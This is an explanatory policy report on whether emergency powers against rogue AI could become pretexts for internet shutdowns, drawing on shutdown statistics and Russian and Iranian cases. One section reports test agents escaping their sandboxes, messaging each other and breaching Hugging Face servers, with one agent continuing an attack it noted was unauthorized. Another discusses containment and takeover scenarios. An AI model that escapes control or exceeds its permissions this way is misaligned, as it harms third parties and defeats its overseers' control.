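# Rogue-AI emergency powers as pretexts for internet shutdowns and censorship

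## What is the worry about rogue-AI emergency powers?

Governments have long been able to shut off the internet for their own populations, and they often do. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) lists 313 shutdowns in 52 countries for 2025. A newer debate is about the powers officials would need to stop an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Most of those powers would apply to an AI company or its computers, but some could apply to the networks everybody uses. An emergency power written for AI might therefore give a government another reason to disconnect its people.

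### What counts as an internet shutdown

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access or of a communication platform, ordered for a particular population or place, usually to control the flow of information. This definition is close to that of the #KeepItOn coalition, an alliance of about 345 organisations that the digital-rights group Access Now launched in 2016. The Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* excludes outages caused by natural disasters, human error or malicious activity. Typically a government orders telecom companies to cut their own service. The companies often comply because they fear for their licences, their equipment or the safety of their staff, according to Access Now's FAQ, *#KeepItOn*.

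The bluntest form of shutdown is the full blackout. Egypt's authorities imposed one for nearly a week during the 2011 uprising, and Tanzania's did so for five days around the election of October 2025. A mobile-only cut leaves fixed lines working, which helps little where people connect mainly by phone. A regional cut takes one state, city or neighbourhood offline. A platform block makes a service such as WhatsApp or Telegram unreachable but leaves the rest of the internet up. Throttling slows a connection or service until it is barely usable. Access Now's *Internet shutdowns and elections handbook* (2021) describes the usual method, which is to push phones from 4G down to 2G. A 4G connection can carry up to 100 megabits a second. A 2G connection carries about a quarter of a megabit, which is enough to send a text message but far too slow for a video of what the police are doing.

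The definition of a shutdown is less clear in borderline cases. Access Now counts a platform block as a shutdown because people use platforms to talk to each other, but it classes the blocking of a news site as censorship. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, separates all content blocking from shutdowns in its policy brief. It is also unclear how long a shutdown can last. Access Now's *#KeepItOn Shutdown Tracker Optimization Project* requires a disruption of more than an hour and sets no upper limit. Feldstein, who studies shutdowns, points out that short disruptions are turning into long-term controls in many countries, which makes it unclear whether "shutdown" is still the right word. That trend matters for anyone drafting a "temporary" emergency power.

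### Rogue AI, and the breach that put it on the agenda

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its operators' control and against their instructions. News reports often use a looser definition. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) applies the phrase to any AI agent that has acted beyond the task it was asked to perform. (An agent is an AI model with tools that let it run code or use websites as well as answer questions.) By that definition, a coding assistant that deletes a file nobody mentioned has gone rogue, which would be a very low bar for declaring an emergency.

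Much of the current discussion stems from a case in July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the usual safeguards and confined the agents to sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited an internal software-package service to reach the internet, left messages there for one another, and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the test. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know whose model was behind it. OpenAI named its own models on 21 July. The known harm was modest. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets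 and some credentials, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. But the way the episode unfolded alarmed people. OpenAI had missed several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, and the company called the breach a "warning shot". Two days after OpenAI's admission, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order that the most powerful AI systems be slowed or stopped, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

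Not everyone accepts the word "rogue" for the breach. In Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), the computer scientist Vishal Misra says the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, inside badly secured sandboxes. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne calls the hack negligence. They have a point, since the agents were trying to score well on a task that people had set. But OpenAI had not given them permission to attack another company, and in the reasoning logs it published, one agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. The definition above fits the breach reasonably well, even if the underlying cause was carelessness.

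Containment means measures to stop a rogue AI from running, spreading or doing harm. No single kill switch exists, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, because powerful AI systems run across many computers at once. Any measure has to act at a specific place, and the choice of place largely determines who else loses service.

### Three places where a stop can act

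The narrowest place to intervene is the AI service itself, the model layer. Here the operator withdraws a model by refusing new requests, ending running sessions and locking away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model behind the July breach, and no customer noticed because it had never released that model. Withdrawing a public model would disrupt its users and every business that had built a product on it. It could also hinder the people handling the emergency. Hugging Face's security staff used AI to work through more than 17,000 logged events from the attack, and had to switch to a freely downloadable model after the safety filters on commercial ones blocked their requests.

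A stop at this layer might not reach every copy of that freely downloadable model either, because a company can withdraw only the copies it controls. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports on a Californian plan for emergency shut-off orders, and the state's acknowledgement that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

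Emergency powers could also reach the compute layer, meaning the data centres and chips that AI runs on. Officials could order an operator to power down a data centre. A British proposal would have allowed this in an extreme case, according to *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр* (Antipov, 2026). *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) reported that the British government soon rejected calls for a last-resort power and said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off".

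Who loses service when a data centre is shut down depends on what it hosts. If it runs only one company's models, the bystanders are that company's customers. But many data centres rent space to thousands of clients, so a shutdown could take down a hospital's booking system along with the AI. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* makes this objection for a single firm, where stopping everything to halt one agent also halts whatever shares its infrastructure. The writer works for a software vendor, but the point does not depend on his employer. In 2024 a faulty security update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. No data centre lost power that day, but the outage gives some idea of how far the loss of a shared service can spread. Authorities may eventually have a more precise tool. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips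 in 2024 that would run only with a valid licence, so that an authority could stop particular chips and leave the rest of the building running.

The network layer consists of the networks that everyone uses. The clearest example of a stop at this layer is an order to cut a country's external links, the cables and gateways that connect it to the rest of the world. Everyone in the country loses foreign websites and services, along with any domestic service that depends on them. People abroad are affected too, including emigrants, who often use apps hosted at home to send money or keep in touch. Other countries can also lose their connections. The Internet Society recounts that when Sudan shut down its internet in 2013, neighbouring Chad went offline too, because Chad's international traffic had no route except through Sudan.

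Despite that disruption, cutting the connection might do little to contain an AI. An AI already running in a domestic data centre would keep its chips and electricity, and one running abroad would lose access to only one country. A narrower measure is network segmentation, which cuts some networks off from others so that traffic, or an AI, cannot pass between them. OpenAI has since done this on a small scale by building more controls to isolate its riskier test workloads from the internet, and the public loses nothing by it. But when a government cuts off a whole population to contain an AI, the act is physically the same as any other internet shutdown, and only the reason for it differs.

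### The worry itself

A government could invoke emergency powers meant for rogue AI when there is no emergency, or use them far beyond what a real emergency requires.

Suppose crowds fill a capital after a disputed election, and the interior ministry falsely announces that hostile AI agents have entered the telephone system and orders mobile data off until further notice. Or suppose agents really have broken into a bank in a provincial town, and the ministry responds by cutting mobile data for a month in the capital, where the crowds are. In both cases the AI is a pretext, meaning a stated reason that either did not motivate the decision or would not have led to it alone. The threat in the second case is real, but the ministry would not have cut mobile data in the capital without the crowds.

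Governments already justify shutdowns by citing public order, national security, misinformation or cheating in exams, but the shutdowns tend to come during conflicts, protests and elections, according to Access Now. Its tracker records the actual cause of a shutdown and the government's stated justification in separate columns. Access Now campaigns against shutdowns, so it is not a neutral judge of motives. Still, the Russian mobile internet shutdowns of 2025 resemble the story of the bank. Officials generally justified them as a defence against drones, but Access Now reports that many happened in areas without drone attacks.

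An AI threat would probably be harder to check than a drone, which leaves wreckage. Hugging Face is a technical company with strong reason to find out who had attacked it, yet five days passed between its disclosure and OpenAI's admission. Even then, the two companies gave materially different accounts of how the agents got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tanzania's election blackout also lasted five days, so a government that blamed a similar shutdown on an unidentified AI could restore service before anyone could contradict it.

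Many governments can already cut the internet without mentioning AI. A rogue-AI emergency power might make doing so easier to defend in law, diplomacy or public opinion.

Honest mistakes are a separate problem from pretexts. Rogue AIs are difficult to detect, and officials will sometimes believe a false alarm. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this will cause some needless stops, which is sensible when the result is a paused experiment but much less so when a city loses its phones. Better detection would reduce these errors, but it would not stop a minister from acting on the pretext of an alarm they never believed. An order given in good faith can also become a pretext if officials keep the shutdown in place after the danger has passed because they find it convenient.

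Using AI as a censorship tool is also different from using rogue AI as a pretext for shutdowns or censorship. A government can have AI systems scan messages, filter posts or pick out dissidents without an emergency. A state with good filters may even have less use for shutdowns. Access Now gives China's systematic censorship and surveillance as one reason it records so few shutdowns there.

### The opposite worry

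Other people fear that a real emergency will come and nobody will have the authority to act. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, Veiga reports. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, told the Associated Press that an agent might arrange to run on an outside provider's hardware, where its original operator could no longer turn it off. Schools, hospitals and water systems would have trouble defending themselves because they can take years to patch their software.

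The July breach gives this fear some support. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the first security incident in early July did not understand what that meant. A law that leaves the decision entirely to the developer depends on the developer noticing the problem. According to Al Bayan, the Californian plan tries to address this by reserving state intervention for grave dangers in which the company cannot or will not act. The Internet Society wants governments to give up shutdowns altogether, but even it accepts that governments have legitimate duties to protect national security and public order. It asks that any restriction on expression be exceptional, grounded in law, necessary and proportionate.

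The case for cutting off the public's internet access depends largely on whether a rogue AI could copy itself onto other people's machines. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that this is "completely unrealistic" for today's strongest models, because they need massive data centres and few places in the world could host them. If he is right, officials could target a few data centres and leave everyone's phones connected. But his argument depends on the size of current models, and it would be weaker if much smaller ones could do the same work. If an AI could run on ordinary servers, officials would have no obvious building to switch off and might try to stop it by restricting the networks instead.

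## How often do governments cut the internet, and which ones do it?

Access Now and its #KeepItOn partners compile the most detailed yearly record of internet shutdowns. In *Rising repression meets global resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio count at least 313 shutdowns in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The 2025 total is the highest since the record began in 2016.

Access Now first reported 283 shutdowns for 2023 and 296 for 2024, but it has since raised both totals because it keeps learning about shutdowns it had missed. In 2024 it also revised its method and began adding cases to past years, including long-running platform blocks that no one had recorded. People still use the old numbers. PureVPN (2026), which sells software for getting around blocks, gave 296 for 2024 in a press release this February.

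The 2025 total is nine higher than the revised figure for 2024 and 17 higher than the 2024 figure as first published. The second comparison is probably fairer, because the 2025 total has not yet been corrected. Either way the rise is small (3 or 6 per cent), and better reporting could explain part of it. The number of countries with shutdowns fell to 52, from 55 in 2024 according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns*.

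### Where people lost access in 2025

More than half of the year's shutdowns happened in Myanmar and India.

| Region | Shutdowns | Countries | Highest counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 195 | 11 | Myanmar 95, India 65, Pakistan 20 |
| Middle East and North Africa, including Sudan and Türkiye | 52 | 15 | Iran 11, Iraq 7, Palestine 7 |
| Rest of Africa | 30 | 15 | Tanzania 8, Cameroon 4, Kenya 3 |
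| Europe and Central Asia | 30 | 8 | Russia 19, Ukraine 4, Belarus 2 |
| The Americas | 6 | 3 | Venezuela 3, Panama 2, United States 1 |

These regional totals are sums of Rosson and Anthonio's country figures, except the African total, which comes directly from Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026). The country figures add up to 314, apparently because one outage appears under both Cameroon and the Central African Republic.

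Each country's figure counts the shutdowns that affected people there, whoever caused them. In Myanmar, the military government that seized power in 2021 imposed 76 of the 95 shutdowns. Eight other parties, including neighbouring states and armed groups fighting the military, imposed the other 19. Thailand twice cut internet, phone and power lines to places just across the border, saying it wanted to stop online scam operations there. Ukrainian hackers caused two of Russia's 19 shutdowns by attacking Russian internet providers. Russian forces caused three of Ukraine's four by firing missiles at the power grid. Altogether, 18 of the year's shutdowns came from outside the country or territory they affected.

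India had the most internet shutdowns of any country for years, until Myanmar overtook it in 2024. India's 65 shutdowns in 2025 were its fewest since 2017. India's count has always been high partly because its courts require officials to publish their shutdown orders. Myanmar's military publishes no such orders, and Access Now thinks it has probably imposed hundreds of local shutdowns in recent years that nobody has been able to document. The true gap between the two countries could therefore be much wider than the documented gap of 30.

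Access Now sorts shutdowns by trigger, meaning the event going on at the time. Armed conflict was the most common trigger for the third year running, with 125 shutdowns in 14 countries. Another 64 shutdowns, in 19 countries, came during protests or political instability, 12 during elections and 11 during school exams. Six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns. The global ranking depends heavily on Asia-Pacific, which had 93 of the 125 conflict shutdowns. Myanmar's civil war probably explains most of those. In sub-Saharan Africa, protests were the most common trigger, with 14 shutdowns, followed by elections with eight.

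Authorities are also getting better at cutting off alternative ways to connect. Satellite services such as Starlink don't rely on local telecom companies, so people can use them to stay online when a government orders those companies to cut access. Access Now recorded 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in 2025, up from four the year before. The methods were mostly crude. Iran made it a crime to buy or use unauthorised terminals, several armed groups in Myanmar confiscated them, and officials in Chad took two refugee camps offline for three days by suddenly demanding permit fees. Tanzania extended its election shutdown order to cover satellite service.

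### The shutdowns that did not end

According to Access Now, 75 shutdowns in 33 countries were still in force at the start of 2026, up from 54 in 26 countries a year earlier. Many of these are platform blocks. Access Now's count of such blocks rose from 58 in 2023 to 77 in 2024 and 94 in 2025, and Facebook and WhatsApp were the most frequent targets.

Access Now counts a continuing shutdown again in each new calendar year, because it considers leaving a shutdown in place to be a decision too. About 54 of the 313 shutdowns it counted in 2025 had therefore begun in earlier years, and roughly 260 were new. The 2026 count started at 75 because that many shutdowns had continued from 2025.

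### Why the United States and Lithuania are on the list

Seven countries first entered the record of shutdowns in 2025, bringing the total since 2016 to 100. The United States is included because TikTok and other apps owned by the Chinese company ByteDance went offline on 18 January, under a law that President Biden had signed and the Supreme Court had upheld on national security grounds. TikTok came back 14 hours later, after President Trump signalled that he would delay enforcement. Lithuania is included because it blocked two Russian social networks, VKontakte and Odnoklassniki, on 9 May under European Union sanctions against Russia.

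Neither government disconnected anyone from the internet, but Access Now counts platform blocks as shutdowns, even those that come from a court ruling or a sanctions regime. Albania also joined the list, for banning TikTok for a year after one teenager killed another. So did Papua New Guinea, whose police minister blocked Facebook for two days to stop "misinformation and pornography". He used a national security law that the government had justified as a measure against terrorism and cybercrime.

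The other three newcomers cut actual connections. Angola turned off internet service for at least three hours on a day of planned protests over fuel prices. Under a state of emergency, Panama suspended internet and mobile phone access in one province for nearly two weeks during protests against pension changes. Cambodia cut its internet links from Thailand during a border dispute.

The claim that 100 countries have had shutdowns is accurate under Access Now's definition, but not all 100 had blackouts. Panama's shutdown would be a closer precedent for an order to take a city offline than Lithuania's block, which would be a weak one.

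### How an outage becomes an entry

A shutdown usually first appears as a sudden fall in traffic. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, publishes graphs of activity by country and network. The Internet Outage Detection and Analysis project (IODA) monitors whether networks are reachable. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) collects tests that volunteers run on their own connections, which can show that WhatsApp is unreachable while everything else works. Sometimes the first sign is a message from a local organisation.

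None of these measurements shows whether a government order or a broken cable caused a disruption. Researchers therefore look for evidence of intent, such as an official order to telecom companies, a statement by a minister, press reports, or accounts from local people. Access Now checks each case by hand and includes it only if it can attribute the disruption to a particular actor and cause. The Internet Society labels each shutdown in its own database, Pulse, as "acknowledged" if a government or internet provider has admitted it, "confirmed" if network measurements support the local reports, and "unconfirmed" if there are only reports. Pulse's staff mark a shutdown as over when traffic returns to at least 80 per cent of its earlier level.

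Small and partial shutdowns are the easiest to miss. A cut in one neighbourhood barely changes national traffic data, and mobile traffic is hard to locate geographically. Throttling leaves the network reachable, so a test that detects only outages will miss it. IODA began work on measuring large-scale throttling only in 2025.

Deciding whether an outage was a deliberate shutdown can require judgement, as a case in Cameroon shows. On 23 October 2025, while officials were counting votes and protesters were in the streets, much of the country lost internet access for about 17 hours. The state telecom company and a private operator blamed a fault at the landing station of an undersea cable. Access Now lists the outage as a shutdown and argues that service came back quickly enough to suggest someone had tampered with the cable. That is fairly weak evidence, because engineers could also repair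 an ordinary equipment fault within a day. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) cites the outage as an example of the confusion between shutdowns and accidents. The timing is suspicious, and Cameroon cut off part of the country for 94 days in 2017, but the cause is still in dispute. The outage also took down the Central African Republic, which gets its internet through Cameroon, so one event appears under two countries.

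### Why another tracker finds far fewer

The Internet Society's totals are less than half of Access Now's. An Internet Society briefing gives 124 shutdowns for 2023, 133 for 2024 and 40 for the first half of 2025. The organization has since audited its records, and Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* reports 916 shutdowns in 61 countries over those seven years, 404 of them in India. Access Now recorded shutdowns in nearly as many countries in 2025 alone.

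Much of the difference comes from what each organisation includes. Pulse covers a platform block only if it is nationwide and affects one of the country's ten most popular web services. It lists no shutdowns in North America, so it omits the TikTok suspension. Pulse also excludes malicious activity, while Access Now includes airstrikes on telecom equipment, cyberattacks and fuel blockades that stop the generators. Since conflict is Access Now's largest category, this probably removes many cases. Despite this exclusion, Pulse includes a 523-day regional outage in Yemen that began when Houthi fighters sabotaged fibre-optic cables.

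The two organisations also count long shutdowns differently. Russia began blocking Facebook, Instagram and X on 26 February 2022, two days after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and has never stopped. Pulse counts this as one shutdown, which had lasted 1,404 days by the end of 2025. Access Now counts it again each year, so adding up its yearly totals from 2022 to 2025 would count the same block at least four times.

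Although Pulse's overall totals are much lower than Access Now's, it records more of the repeated short shutdowns that governments impose during exams. It has 59 exam shutdowns worldwide for 2025, against Access Now's 11, apparently because it splits them more finely. During Iraq's school exams that year, the authorities turned off the internet for about two hours a day to prevent cheating, causing 36 nationwide disruptions and another 16 in the Kurdistan region. Access Now counts six shutdowns, one for each exam period, because it aims to count decisions and the authorities decided on each timetable once.

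How Access Now counts shutdowns will affect Russia's total, because it has not yet counted most of the country's mobile internet cuts. Its partners report hundreds to thousands of disruptions across almost every region since May 2025, but its database so far includes only 17 shutdowns that Russian authorities imposed at home. If Access Now treats each governor's order as a separate decision, Russia could overtake Myanmar. If it groups the orders by region or stated reason, Russia's total might rise by only a few dozen.

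A ranking of countries by number of shutdowns is not very informative on its own. Changes over time within one database are more reliable, as long as the method stays the same and all the figures come from the same edition.

### What the numbers can and cannot tell

The records are good evidence that shutdowns are widespread. Two organisations that count shutdowns by different rules both find them in dozens of countries, on several continents, and under both elected and military governments. Access Now recorded at least one shutdown on every day of 2025.

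In the Internet Society's data, 71 per cent of shutdowns ended within a day and 95 per cent within 30 days. Among national blackouts, 83 per cent lasted a day or less, and the longest between 2019 and 2025 lasted 102 days. Some regional shutdowns have gone on much longer, perhaps because cutting off only one region limits the cost to the government. Ethiopia kept Tigray offline for about 819 days during the civil war there, and India kept Jammu and Kashmir under a shutdown for more than 550 days.

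Many blocks on particular services end quickly, but those still in force have a median age of more than 900 days. This is probably the most useful finding in the data for anyone designing an emergency power meant to lapse when the emergency ends. A government under pressure to restore the internet usually does so within days. It faces much less pressure to restore one messaging app, so the block can easily become permanent.

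The Internet Society's report also examines whether shutdowns spread between neighbours, using data from 2020 to 2025 on countries with no earlier recorded shutdown. These countries had a 9.5 per cent chance of a first shutdown in years after a bordering country had one, compared with about 1 per cent in other years. Governments may be copying each other, but neighbours also tend to share wars, election calendars and unstable politics. The analysis did not control for any of these, so the ninefold difference is a poor measure of how much copying goes on.

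The totals are a poor measure of how many people lost access or how badly. Togo and the United States each have one shutdown for 2025. After a crackdown on protests in which seven people reportedly died, Togo's authorities throttled the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for more than two months and blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram and YouTube. In the United States, one company's apps went offline for 14 hours. The Taliban's shutdowns in Afghanistan cut off more than 43 million people but count as four, fewer than Jordan's. Access Now records the length, area and type of each shutdown, so researchers can separate blackouts from app blocks, but its data has no column for the number of people affected.

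It is also usually hard to tell from these counts why a government cut the internet. Access Now assigns a shutdown's trigger by judging the surrounding events, but a shutdown during a protest isn't necessarily a response to it. The Internet Society's largest category, with 389 of the 916 cases, is "government action", which it uses when it knows that a government ordered the shutdown but not why. Testing an official explanation requires evidence about the particular case.

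### The record so far in 2026

There is no total for 2026 yet, but the individual cases from this year are serious. Access Now published its 2025 report on 31 March 2026, so the next one will probably appear in spring 2027.

Uganda cut internet access and blocked social media around the January election that gave President Museveni a seventh term. By the time Access Now's report came out, Russia was blocking eleven platforms nationwide, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and YouTube.

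Iran's blackout is the largest case. The authorities shut down the internet nationwide on 8 January 2026 in response to mass protests. By 12 February, a US-based human rights group had confirmed that 7,002 people, including some security officers, had been killed during the unrest, and it was investigating more than 11,000 further cases. Millions of Iranians were still offline in March, when the United States and Israel were attacking the country. Iran had also gone almost completely offline from 16 to 21 June 2025, during its war with Israel. Officials mostly cited national security for that shutdown, and a government spokesperson said it was a response to Israeli cyberattacks.

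The Internet Society's August 2026 report described the January shutdown as ongoing and said that it later appeared to be linked to the airstrikes. About seven months had passed by then, roughly twice the length of the longest national shutdown in the 2019–2025 data. Under the 80 per cent rule, however, a shutdown stays open in Pulse even after a good part of the traffic has returned, so some people may have had access for much of that time. Iran has been building a system of tiered access, with allowlists (lists of approved sites or users that stay connected while everything else is cut) and a domestic network that keeps working when the links abroad are down. A government that can keep its banks and ministries online in this way can probably keep everyone else disconnected for much longer.

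## How can a pretext be told from a real reason?

Outsiders can check whether the official reason for a shutdown fits the facts. If officials cut mobile data to stop drones, the cuts should come when drones are a danger, in places they might attack, and end when the danger does. This comparison can show how much of a shutdown the official reason explains, but it can't prove why a minister ordered it.

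### Official reasons and the events around them

Officials often give no reason. Rosson and Anthonio found that, outside India, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests or political instability in 2025. When officials did give a reason, they cited national security or public safety, although most of these shutdowns came during protests against the government or by opposition parties. A protest can turn violent, so "public safety" may be sincere, but the claim is very hard to test because it is vague enough to apply to almost any crowd.

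More specific reasons are easier to compare with events. These examples all come from Rosson and Anthonio's record of 2025.

| Measure | Official reason | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea blocked Facebook for two days | "Misinformation and pornography" | The prime minister was due in court in a corruption case |
| The Taliban cut internet and phone services in Afghanistan | To "curb immorality" | The Taliban was extending its censorship |
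| Sudan blocked WhatsApp calls | "National security concerns" | A civil war |
| Pakistan suspended mobile service in several cities | Security and public safety | A major religious commemoration |
| Iraq cut the internet for about two hours a day | Cheating in exams | School exams |

Iraq's explanation fits best because the cuts follow the exam timetable, so preventing cheating is very probably the real reason. Cutting off a whole country to stop some pupils from cheating is still wildly disproportionate, but a government can take a disproportionate measure for the reason it gives. Papua New Guinea's explanation looks worse because of the court date, but a politician in a long corruption case has many awkward dates, and a two-day block could fall on one by chance.

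### Five tests

A shutdown meant to stop a threat should begin when the threat appears. If it begins with a protest or a vote, the timing counts against the official reason. The order of events also matters. Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025 because they had not met new registration rules. Mass protests followed, more than 75 people reportedly died, and the prime minister resigned. Someone who knew only that the block and the protests happened in the same week might think the government was trying to silence protesters, but the block set off the protests.

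Geographic fit is the match between the area under threat and the area that loses service. A government may reasonably protect a factory or an air base before anyone attacks it, so a shutdown in a region that has not been attacked is fairly weak evidence of a pretext. The evidence is stronger if the region has nothing an attacker would want to hit.

The length of a shutdown is most useful as a test when the danger has a clear end, such as the last exam or the all-clear after an air raid. If the stated reason is real, service should return soon afterwards. Many threats have no clear end, so officials can say for months that the danger persists.

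A government can support its stated reason by publishing evidence, such as a written order, a list of attacks or a technical account of how the shutdown helps. In wartime it may have honest reasons for keeping some of this secret, so silence alone is weak evidence of a pretext. Officials need to show both that a threat exists and that disconnecting the public reduces it.

Most shutdowns have exceptions, which can help show whether the official reason is real because they should fit that reason. If the aim is to stop drones, officials can leave home broadband running, because a drone in flight cannot use it. But that aim would not explain why they keep friendly news sites online and cut off critical ones.

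### Russia's mobile internet cuts

Russia's mobile internet cuts began around the Victory Day celebrations of May 2025. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, blamed a "dangerous neighbor", according to The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet. The cuts spread quickly after 1 June, when Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with more than a hundred small drones in Operation Spiderweb. Operators guided the drones over mobile networks, according to Meduza (2025), another independent outlet. So the threat was real, and cutting mobile data could plausibly have disrupted that attack. The Star's *Russia counters Ukrainian drones by turning off Russians’ mobile Internet* (2025) accepts the official explanation and calls the shutdowns collateral damage of the war.

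The most useful data on timing come from The Insider's *Russia shut down mobile internet 200 times in May and June*. The Insider and Na Svyazi, a project that monitors Russian internet connections, compared at least 200 mobile shutdowns between 1 May and 18 June 2025 with 263 confirmed drone attacks. Only 78 of the shutdowns (39 per cent) coincided with an attack.

That figure, which critics often cite as evidence of a pretext, should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Russia has more than 80 regions and the study covered 49 days, which makes roughly 4,000 combinations of a region and a day. If each attack affected one region on one day, a shutdown placed at random would have coincided with an attack only 6 or 7 per cent of the time, and the real overlap is several times higher. Part of the difference is probably because western Russia has more attacks and more shutdowns. Drones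 do seem to have prompted many of the shutdowns, but the other 122 still need an explanation.

Geography gives a similarly mixed result. The Insider found shutdowns in at least 26 regions with no reported drone activity in those seven weeks, and some places that lost service were thousands of kilometres from the front. However, Spiderweb had just shown that distance was no protection. Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026) points out that officials may have acted in advance because they feared attacks on military sites or arms factories. A governor who had read about the attack on the bombers might well have cut the internet more often than necessary out of caution.

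The way officials carried out some of the cuts is harder to explain as air defence. The Insider reports that in June 2025 operators in a region often lost service one after another over several days, much as they would during maintenance. This would do little to cut a drone's connection, because the attacker could use a SIM card from an operator that was still working. Users in some regions also could not load certain foreign websites, while Russian ones still worked. Na Svyazi had recorded such restrictions in 33 regions by late June. The Insider suggests that the authorities may have been testing equipment for controlling traffic.

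Most of the early cuts lasted from a few hours to several days. But Meduza reported that by August 2025, people in parts of the Nizhny Novgorod region had been without mobile internet for more than two months. No air raid lasts that long, and although officials could argue that the region's important sites faced a constant threat, that argument would justify a permanent shutdown.

A long mobile blackout began in Moscow on 5 March 2026, according to Dagens' *Even the Russian parliament has now been hit by the mobile blackout* (2026), and a week later members of parliament were walking to a nearby bank branch to look for a signal. Businesses reportedly lost up to 5 billion roubles. According to The Insider's *Parliament and the people are united*, Peskov said only that the measures were for security and would last "as long as necessary". Outsiders had no way to tell when that condition was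 met. But the loss of service inside parliament suggests that the cut was not aimed solely at the government's opponents.

The published evidence for the Russian government's stated reason is weak. The digital ministry says that local shutdowns make drones less accurate and help to repel attacks. Access Now (2026) finds "limited evidence of their necessity", and experts interviewed by The Insider disagree about whether they work. Sergei Tovkach, who runs a Russian drone company, said the shutdowns worked and that drones had "stopped hitting their targets". The Ukrainian aviation expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi doubted that long-range drones rely on mobile internet at all. Both men have a side in the war. But Tovkach also said it was technically possible to cut off only the drones. If he is right, the authorities could have protected the same targets without disconnecting the people who lived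 near them, which considerably weakens the official case.

The exceptions have grown into a ministry allowlist, which by April 2026 contained more than 500 Russian services, including government sites, online shops, transport services and some news media, according to CNews' *В центре Москвы начались проблемы с мобильным интернетом* (2026). An allowlist could be part of a genuine defence, because a drone that can reach only approved sites cannot reach its pilot's server, but it would also suit a censor. The drone threat might explain why a list exists, but it does not explain why some news outlets are on it and others are not.

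### Summits and an election

The St Petersburg economic forum of June 2026 shows that the same shutdown can pass a test for a real reason in the morning and fail it by lunchtime. Mobile internet began to fail at about one in the morning on 3 June, the opening day, and there was clear evidence of danger. Two hours later the governor of the surrounding region warned of slower connections because of drones. Charter 97's *В Санкт-Петербурге отключили мобильный интернет* (2026) reports that he said air defences had shot down 59 of them, and that an oil terminal caught fire. *У Санкт-Петербурзі в перший день економічного форуму масово вимкнули мобільний інтернет* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet NV, adds that satellite images confirmed the fire and that another broke out three kilometres from the forum's main venue.

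The authorities lifted the drone alert after eight o'clock, but mobile internet did not come back. Two days later, residents were still complaining about messaging apps and websites that would not load, according to Piter.TV's *Петербуржцы пожаловались на работу мобильного интернета*. Vladimir Putin was due to speak at the forum that day. The attack explains the shutdown while drones were overhead, but the rest of it looks more like protection for the event and its guests.

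Moscow authorities now announce such cuts beforehand. The digital ministry warned of possible restrictions inside the Third Ring Road, a 35-kilometre loop around the city centre, from 27 to 29 October 2026, during a summit of gas-exporting countries and another with African leaders. Restrictions could start at 11:30 on the first two days and 9:30 on the third, but the ministry gave no end time, as iXBT's *Минцифры* (2026) noted. Phone calls, home internet, Wi-Fi and the allowlist would keep working. Officials cannot know three days ahead when drones will arrive, so the cuts follow the summit timetable. They could still be a sincere precaution, since Ukrainian drones had hit a data centre of the internet company Yandex in Vladimir earlier that month.

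The Financial Times has linked Moscow's outages to Putin's personal security and the Kremlin's fear of assassination, according to RBC-Ukraine's *У Петербурзі на три дні можуть вимкнути мобільний інтернет* (2026). This would explain why so many cuts coincide with his appearances. The explanation falls between the official reason and the critics' account. The authorities would be responding to a real danger from drones, but protecting one man is a much weaker reason to cut off a city than protecting the public.

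The parliamentary election of 18 to 20 September 2026 was a harder case. iGuides' *Россию ненадолго отключат от мобильного интернета и сотовой связи* (2026) reported that in June the head of the election commission, Ella Pamfilova, had asked people not to grumble about lost connections, because officials had to weigh convenience against lives. The day before voting began, she warned of "unintended" disruption. The commission had put extra Wi-Fi in polling stations and placed its voting sites on the allowlist, according to AppleInsider.ru's *Отключение мобильного интернета в России 18-20 сентября*. Moise's *Incident la alegerile din Moscova* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that drones attacked Moscow in large numbers on the final day. Pamfilova's security warning therefore had a basis. But the commission's precautions kept the official vote online during a cut and did nothing for a website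 that reported on fraud, unless it was also on the allowlist.

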